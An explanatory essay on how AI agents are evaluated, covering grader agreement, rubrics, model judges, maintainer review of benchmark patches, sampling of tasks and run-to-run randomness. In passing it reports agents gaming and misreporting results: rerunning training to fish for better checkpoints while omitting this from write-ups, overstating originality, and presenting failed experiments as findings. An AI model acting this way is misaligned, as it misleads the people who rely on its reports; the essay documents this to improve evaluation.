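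The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. An automated test would not have caught this, because the experiments ran properly.

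The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. With scores this low, a moderate bias would not have changed the verdict, but it could easily decide a borderline case. Mixing in a paper by other people would be a good check on the reviewers, but other people have seldom answered the same unpublished question.

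### How much do experts agree?

Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

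Agreement on three quarters of the papers sounds respectable, but committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. The two findings together imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each had picked its quarter at random, both would have accepted about 6% of the papers and both would have rejected about 56%, so they would have agreed on 62.5% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

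kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, with a comparison counted as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less suitable for verdicts with three ordered values. If wins and losses were equally common and ties rare, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be roughly 0.42.

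Graders agree more often by chance when one verdict dominates. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random one time in eight would agree 78% of the time. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's, which is plausible, but some of the increase is due to chance.

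Experts' grades can be useful even when the experts disagree, because random differences largely average out over many comparisons. GDPval used nine comparisons for each task and model (three attempts, each with three graders). But averaging doesn't remove shared tastes, so if most experts in a field are too easily impressed by good layout, the average grade will still favor it too much.

Preference votes use the same format with far less care. A website shows a user two anonymous answers to a question, and the user picks one. The organisers often convert the votes into ratings with a formula from chess:

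expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, it should win about 64% of their contests. Votes are easy to collect in large numbers, and they are a sensible way to judge tone or the look of a web page. But someone who spends half a minute on a vote can't check a tax calculation, and developers can manipulate voting leaderboards.

### Rubrics

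A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted. It replaces one large judgment with many small ones, on which graders are more likely to agree. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade agents that had to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Two engineers drafted each rubric, which the agents never saw, and one of the original paper's authors helped to correct it.

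Each rubric is a tree. The top level covers the whole task, for example reproducing the paper's main contributions, and the branches below it cover the separate contributions. The branches divide until an expert can check each criterion in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these smallest criteria. Each is used to check whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper.

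The grader marks each of these final criteria 1 or 0. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, and so on up to the top. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats an old one, and an agent implements and runs only the new one. An invented rubric for this paper might look like this:

| Branch | Weight | Criteria, with weights | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
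| Code | 3 | New method written (2): pass. Old method written (1): fail. | 2/3 |
| Execution | 2 | New method trained (1): pass. Old method trained (1): fail. | 1/2 |
| Results | 1 | New method beats old method (1): fail. | 0 |

The agent scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 50%, without making the comparison that the paper was about. If the results had a weight of 5 instead of 1, the same work would score 30%. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid.

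The choice of criteria made a large difference to scores on PaperBench. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that asks only for code and doesn't run it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated.

A rubric score also has no obvious pass mark. The original authors' code would not score 100%, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. People with machine learning PhDs, or studying for one, reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each. That makes o1's 26.6% on the same papers look better than it would by itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on rubrics for work done by Epoch AI's own staff, which doesn't mean that the models could do two thirds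 of the jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests on six models, none of which met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

Rubrics typically fail by giving no credit to good work that meets none of their criteria. This is a limited problem in PaperBench, where the paper largely determines what the agent should produce, but a serious one in original research. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, a potentially interesting and counterintuitive result. A rubric based on the authors' own paper would probably have had no criterion for this result, but a human reviewer could notice it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reading a sample of submissions before they finalise the rubric, and by regrading everything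 if they add a criterion later.

### Model judges

Grading one PaperBench submission by hand takes an expert many hours, so Starace and colleagues used a model judge, which is a language model that grades work. It grades one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the paper, the criterion, related parts of the rubric and the relevant files from the submission. If the files are too long, the judge first ranks them by relevance, and the prompt includes at most the top ten. The judge explains its reasoning and gives a verdict, which another model converts to 1 or 0.

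The researchers checked the judge against their own hand grading of partial reproductions of five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 83% of the criteria, averaged over the papers, compared with 48% for random guessing. The larger o1 reached 84% but cost more than 12 times as much, and the small GPT-4o-mini reached only 63%. Most criteria in the benchmark concern code or its execution, so these results also indicate how well models of early 2025 judged code. However, five papers is a small sample, and the researchers did not test submissions designed to mislead the judge, leaving that to others.

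A judge with 83% accuracy can still distort scores considerably. If it grades 83% of the passes and 83% of the failures correctly, a submission that meets 20% of the criteria would score about 30%, by the same arithmetic as for faulty tests.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to make GDPval's comparisons. The model agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The same rough correction for chance widens the gap, giving about 0.31 and 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from automatic grading because the model had no internet access, could run only Python, and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

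Model judges have several well-known biases, and evaluators can test for each of them:

- **Order.** A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, or whichever it reads last. Evaluators can run every pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks, balanced the positions instead. This stops the order from favouring one side on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.
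- **Length.** Long answers can seem more thorough than they are. A fixed penalty for length would be crude, since the longer answer is sometimes better. It makes more sense to check whether the judge picks the longer answer more often than experts do on the same pairs.
- **Style.** Confident wording and neat headings can hide weak content. To measure the effect, evaluators can have someone rewrite an answer without changing its substance and then run the judge again.
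- **Favour for its own outputs.** GDPval's judge agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

Many checks against human labels are too small to detect such biases. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Gemini's verdicts matched the experts' in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. All 32 comparisons also involved work by a single model, GLM 5.2, so they could not show whether the judge favoured some models over others. Three model judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because they may share biases.

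Checking an AI reviewer also requires both good and bad work. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, while an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Human experts rejected both final papers, which fits the harsher tool's verdicts, but a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviews reflected the papers' quality. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provides even less evidence. Its AI reviewers rated agents' papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated the ratings against human decisions.

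### High agreement can hide favouritism

Suppose experts compare 100 pieces of work by system A with human work, then do the same for system B, and prefer each system's work 50 times. A model judge then grades the same work and disagrees with the experts on 20 verdicts for each system, so it agrees with them 80% of the time for both.

If the mistakes go equally in both directions, each system still scores 50%. But suppose the judge comes from A's developer and favours A's style. All 20 mistakes on A's work turn losses into wins, and all 20 on B's turn wins into losses, so A scores 70% and B scores 30%. The judge still agrees with the experts 80% of the time, but its scores put two equally good systems 40 points apart.

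Even in cases less extreme than this one, a judge that is wrong on 5% of verdicts can create a gap of up to 10 points, enough to reorder a close leaderboard. As with faulty tests, a single correction for grader error can't fix this.

Evaluators should therefore have experts check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system, and count separately the wins it wrongly gave and wrongly withheld. Lower agreement between judge and experts on one company's models, as in GDPval, is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the judge favoured or penalised those models. Using judges from several developers can reduce the effect of a judge favouring its own outputs, but it won't help much if all the judges favour long, polished answers.

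### Measured outcomes

Some tasks have no single right answer but do have a clear aim, such as making a program faster. Evaluators can measure the result and ignore the agent's method. In the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier on one graphics chip (GPU). The classifier had to reach 94% accuracy, so they couldn't save time by training it badly. The standard to beat was the best existing solution.

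Epoch AI used a measured outcome to test whether agents can invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. The human standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it, and neither had access to the internet. The result is a share of the human gain:

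share of human gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (human method's score − baseline)

For example, if the baseline were 50, the human method 60 and the agent's method 53.5, the share would be 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the allowed part of the method, the share fell to 15%. So people have to decide what to hold constant even when the outcome is measured. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

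Random variation can also inflate scores. In the example above, the human gain is ten points. If repeating the same training run shifts the score by one point, an agent can get a tenth of the human gain by luck, and more if it repeats the run many times and keeps the best result. Both models reran nearly identical training in this way. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

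The researchers had to check each result themselves and exclude the gains from reruns. Evaluators can avoid relying on an agent's own figures by running the finished method several times themselves. Similarly, PaperBench runs each submission on a fresh machine before grading, so results that an agent merely typed into a file do not count as reproduced.

Published methods are an imperfect human standard too, because they are selected successes, and most ideas that researchers try never become published methods. Reaching 15% of a published method's gain therefore does not make an agent 15% as good as a researcher. Many parts of research also have no such measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the examples of choosing hypotheses and recognising that an approach has failed.

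### Choosing a method

If the aim is a number people care about, such as running time, it is best to measure that number. Measuring is often cheap, but the work being measured may be expensive. Each agent in Epoch AI's study used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and people still had to read the results.

Rubrics suit tasks for which experts can say beforehand what a good result must contain, such as reproducing a known experiment or preparing a standard document. Most of the work goes into writing the rubric. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert paid $100 an hour would then need about 12 hours to grade one submission, while their model judge cost $66. Grading one submission for each of the 20 papers would therefore cost $24,000 with experts and about $1,300 with the model.

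Experts are the better choice when quality depends on the whole piece of work, or when a good answer might take an unexpected form. In GDPval, an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at typical wages. At that rate, nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, though the real figure is probably lower because graders who already know a task should work faster. Kirgis and colleagues needed reviews that took days, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

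Model judges are cheap enough to run after every change to a system. A reasonable compromise is to use them for routine testing and pay experts to grade a random sample from every system in the comparison. Evaluators need to repeat the expert grading as models improve, because the grades from GDPval's judge matched the experts' grades most closely on the weakest models.

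## Does a high score mean the model is useful on real work?

A score with no grading mistakes can still be a poor measure of how useful a model is. A grader usually checks only part of what makes work good. For example, tests can show that a bug is gone, but not that the next programmer will understand the fix. The tasks are also only a sample of the work people do, and often an unrepresentative one.

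### Would maintainers accept the patches?

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from METR, which asked four active maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 296 patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the hidden tests. METR asked the maintainers to accept each patch or request changes, as they would with an ordinary pull request, and didn't tell them who or what had written it.

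The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, because on average the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get 50%. It counted any patch that failed the tests as a rejection. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

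These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers thus rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR says in its summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of them.

The adjustment depends on just 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

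The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, contained bugs or broke other code, which stronger tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which no test of the program's behaviour would expose. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were approved barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejections were for code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

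The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how much of these differences comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human patches, which would make the 68% too high and exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study of 18 larger tasks, had counted inadequate tests and documentation as reasons not to merge.

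METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

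### Newer models and real merges

Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with newer models. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding as one reason for building it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

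One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer made this a blocker, and a test that compared only the program's output would have missed it.

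In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October with larger tasks and more blockers, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%. So models a year newer than the ones METR tested still had serious difficulty meeting maintainers' standards.

FrontierCode is weaker evidence than a blind review, though, because the maintainers set their criteria beforehand and a model judge applies some of them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-bench Pro, but they apply the figure to false acceptances in one place and to all misclassifications in another. Cognition also supplies the results itself. Epoch AI's verdict on the previous version, in *FrontierCode 1.1*, is "Not enough info".

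Researchers can also check whether projects on GitHub merge agents' pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests and reports that projects merged 64% of the bug fixes and 55% of the changes meant to improve performance. Projects merged 82% of the bug fixes from OpenAI's Codex agent.

These rates are much higher than METR's, but they measure something else. People choose which jobs to give an agent, and they can send the work back or correct it before merging. Some are probably merging changes to their own projects, where nobody else has to approve them. An unmerged change isn't necessarily a bad one, either. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes and found that many went unmerged because of failing tests or incomplete work, but some because of workflow or timing.

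A merge doesn't prove that the work was good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes meant to improve performance and found that nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of these later fixes, so people were spared much of the extra work.

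### What work do the tasks represent?

A survey of 500 people is informative about a country only if the pollster gave everyone there a fair chance of being included. Similarly, to interpret a benchmark score, we need to know what population of tasks it is meant to represent and how the benchmark's makers chose tasks from that population.

Nobody drew the tasks in SWE-bench Verified at random from the work of programmers. The makers took what they could grade. Their insistence on fixes that came with tests favours small, isolated bugs. By keeping only clear issues, the later reviewers also left out an ordinary part of a programmer's job, which is working out what an unclear request means. Brand and Denain broke down what was left:

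| Feature | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Project | 12 Python projects; the five largest supply over 80% of tasks, the five smallest about 8% |
| Age | Half from 2020 or earlier, some up to 12 years old |
| Type of work | 87% bug fixes, 9% new features, 4% restructuring of existing code |
| Estimated time for an engineer | 39% under 15 minutes, 52% from 15 minutes to an hour, 8% from one to four hours, three tasks longer |
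| Average lines changed | 5 in the shortest group, 14 in the next, 50 in the one-to-four-hour group |

The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers do four of the tasks in the shortest group, and the tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The engineers may have been slower because they didn't know the projects well, and four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 496.

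A score on this benchmark is thus an estimate of how often an agent can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. Somebody with a different mix of work can adjust it:

expected success = sum over kinds of task of (share of that kind in the work × success rate on that kind)

Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks that take under an hour and 30% of longer ones. On a benchmark with 91% short tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, it would score about 85%. A team whose requests are half short and half long should expect 60% from the same agent. But a team can adjust a score for its own mix of tasks only if the benchmark contains a reasonable number of each kind. Three tasks of more than four hours are too few to give a usable success rate, and a set of Python tasks can't give one for Java.

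Other benchmarks take their tasks from companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test built from licensed private production code, including code from an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Because the code is private, it is also less likely to be in models' training data.

In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some get the rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Some customers are exempt no matter which of these the business does. The agent has to handle all these cases, keep issuing invoices when the tax service rejects an address, and report each sale once the customer has paid. By contrast, a typical SWE-bench Verified task requires changing only a few lines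 of one library.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result on Real-SWE, solving its tasks in 38.8% of runs, while the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February. This gap is not a reliable estimate of how much worse models do on real work, partly because Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Running each task eight times makes it clearer how reliably a model solves those ten, but hardly improves the estimate for other tasks. The sample is also not random, because Specific Labs looked for companies with strong engineering teams and demanding workloads. And since the tasks differ from SWE-bench Verified's in length, difficulty and the number of services involved, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the code being private.

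Researchers also disagree about which kinds of work a benchmark should cover. GDPval spreads its tasks over 44 occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and it leaves out government and real estate.

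GDPval is closer to what an economist interested in the whole workforce would want, while GDPx suits an investor interested in the most lucrative uses. A company buying a programming tool shouldn't rely on the average score from either. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, yet Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

### Construct validity

People often want to know whether a model is good at programming or reasoning, not just how often it succeeds on a defined kind of task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a capability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

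Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as anxiety. When there is no agreed outcome to check a test against, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) proposes working out what the theory of the trait predicts and seeing whether the scores fit. For example, people should score higher on an anxiety test just before an operation than a month after it. If they don't, there is a fault in the test or the theory, and it takes more evidence to find out which. No single correlation can establish validity in this sense, so the evidence has to accumulate.

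Scores on a benchmark should broadly agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on a programming benchmark followed mathematics scores as closely as they followed other programming scores, the benchmark might be measuring general ability or the size of the model. Other kinds of validity concern how well a benchmark matches real work. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, which Brand and Denain's breakdown calls into question for SWE-bench Verified. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance.

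Benchmark makers often neglect this kind of evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning that the makers took whatever data was at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part.
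- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam, as an example of the problem with convenience sampling. Because students take it without a calculator, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are harder for language models.

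The 53.4% is the share of benchmarks whose makers presented evidence of validity, and even a weak argument could count, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks are valid. The review also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses most of the programming benchmarks that companies now quote. Only 5.7% of its benchmarks concerned code generation. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers with two reviewers (kappa = 0.52).

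### Can a benchmark still rank models correctly?

METR accepts that benchmarks can help to compare models. A benchmark that overstates how useful models are can still be good enough for choosing between two of them, but, as with errors in the tests, the ranking is reliable only if the overstatement is about the same for every model.

METR's data allow a small test of this. METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

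| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks are too similar in length, but GPT-5 probably fell because maintainers noticed poor code quality that the tests didn't measure.

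The two latest versions of FrontierCode agree better. Cognition gives scores on both for eight models. The top two keep their places, five others move by one place, and SWE-2 falls from third to sixth. The rank correlation is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the gap between the best and worst models grows from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0, so the older version gave little idea of how far behind the weaker models were. The agreement is limited evidence about real work, because the same company built both versions by the same method and they could share blind spots.

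Comparing benchmarks from different makers is more informative. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on that index, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Real-SWE, which uses private code, also ranks Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra.

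If software benchmarks measure something distinct from general ability, one would hope to see them rank models differently from the overall index. Claude Fable 5.1's lead on Real-SWE is only slight evidence of this, with 31 successful runs out of 80 against 27. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more striking case, because it was only two points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but came last of the eight models on Real-SWE, with 16.2%. Anyone choosing a model for programming should probably give the overall index little weight.

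Outside programming, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The two models ranked in the same order on FrontierCode, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on its full set of tasks. A reader could have guessed from the FrontierCode results which model would do better on the freelance projects, but not that both would fail more than 90% of them.

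The level of the score matters when deciding whether to hand work over to a model. The leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted the models' work at Epoch AI, every piece would have been rejected or sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to catch mistakes like this, which reduces the time the model saves.

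The one exception was making basic charts, which Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI therefore partly automated that step and dropped the task from its evaluation. This is sensible for a test of what models can't yet do, but it means the 65% average excludes work the models already do well. The average could stay at 65% for years even as Epoch AI's staff handed more and more tasks over to models.

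## How much of a score is chance?

Claude Fable 5.1's lead of four runs out of 80 over GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE could easily be luck. Luck affects a score in two ways. A different set of tasks might have suited the system better or worse, and the system might have done better or worse on another attempt at the same tasks.

### Running the same agent again

Researchers can measure how much attempts vary by running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with twelve configurations, combining three open models, two scaffolds and two settings of the models' randomness. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

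Changing the memory or time limits can also change a score, but here every run of a configuration used the same settings. The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who happened to get the lowest score before changing the scaffold and the highest afterwards would think the change had added five points, when it might have had no effect.

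The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so a better measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The difference between two runs varies more than a single run's score, because chance affects both runs. Using the median, the standard deviation of that difference is 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A two-point improvement between one run before a change and one run after it is therefore no bigger than the usual noise.

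An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its average score does. In *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold of that name, six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run, so different runs must have solved different tasks.

Newer agents' results also vary between attempts. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) presents a benchmark on which agents built from models such as GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times. Across all pairings of agent and task, all three attempts succeeded in 16.2%, all three failed in 60.9%, and the results were mixed in the other 22.8%. In more than half of the pairings with at least one success, the agent also failed at least once.

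### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output.

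In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. It was at least as high as at the normal temperature for all six pairings of model and scaffold.

The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 100 billion billion and then subtracts 100 billion billion, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects language models. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one has the higher probability.

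The company sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. But in a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds to do what the usual software did in 26.

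Small differences between an agent's runs can grow, because everything the agent writes becomes part of its input for the next step. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to change Django so that programs could loop over the pages of a long list. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

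We can't be sure that the choice of words caused the failure, since the runs had many later chances to go right or wrong. How early the runs first differ also seems to matter little. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, but the scores varied just as much.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's average score in that scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0 it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the luck in each attempt but makes the score depend more on which of the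 two questions is in the test.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent attempts each task several times, evaluators can report more than its average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the average success rate, pass@1.

Suppose an agent has made *m* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded, and someone picks *k* of those attempts at random. Writing C(*m*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*:

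pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the chance of picking only failures, while the pass^k formula gives the chance of picking only successes. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at a task, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. Ten of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 110/120, or about 92%. Another ten contain only successes, so pass^3 is 10/120, or about 8%.

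The counting formulas are right on average. A quicker method treats the agent's true success rate as exactly 50%, which gives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% for pass@3 and 0.5³ = 12.5% for pass^3. On average, this method makes pass@3 too low and pass^3 too high, because the agent's true rate may be higher or lower than its rate in those ten attempts.

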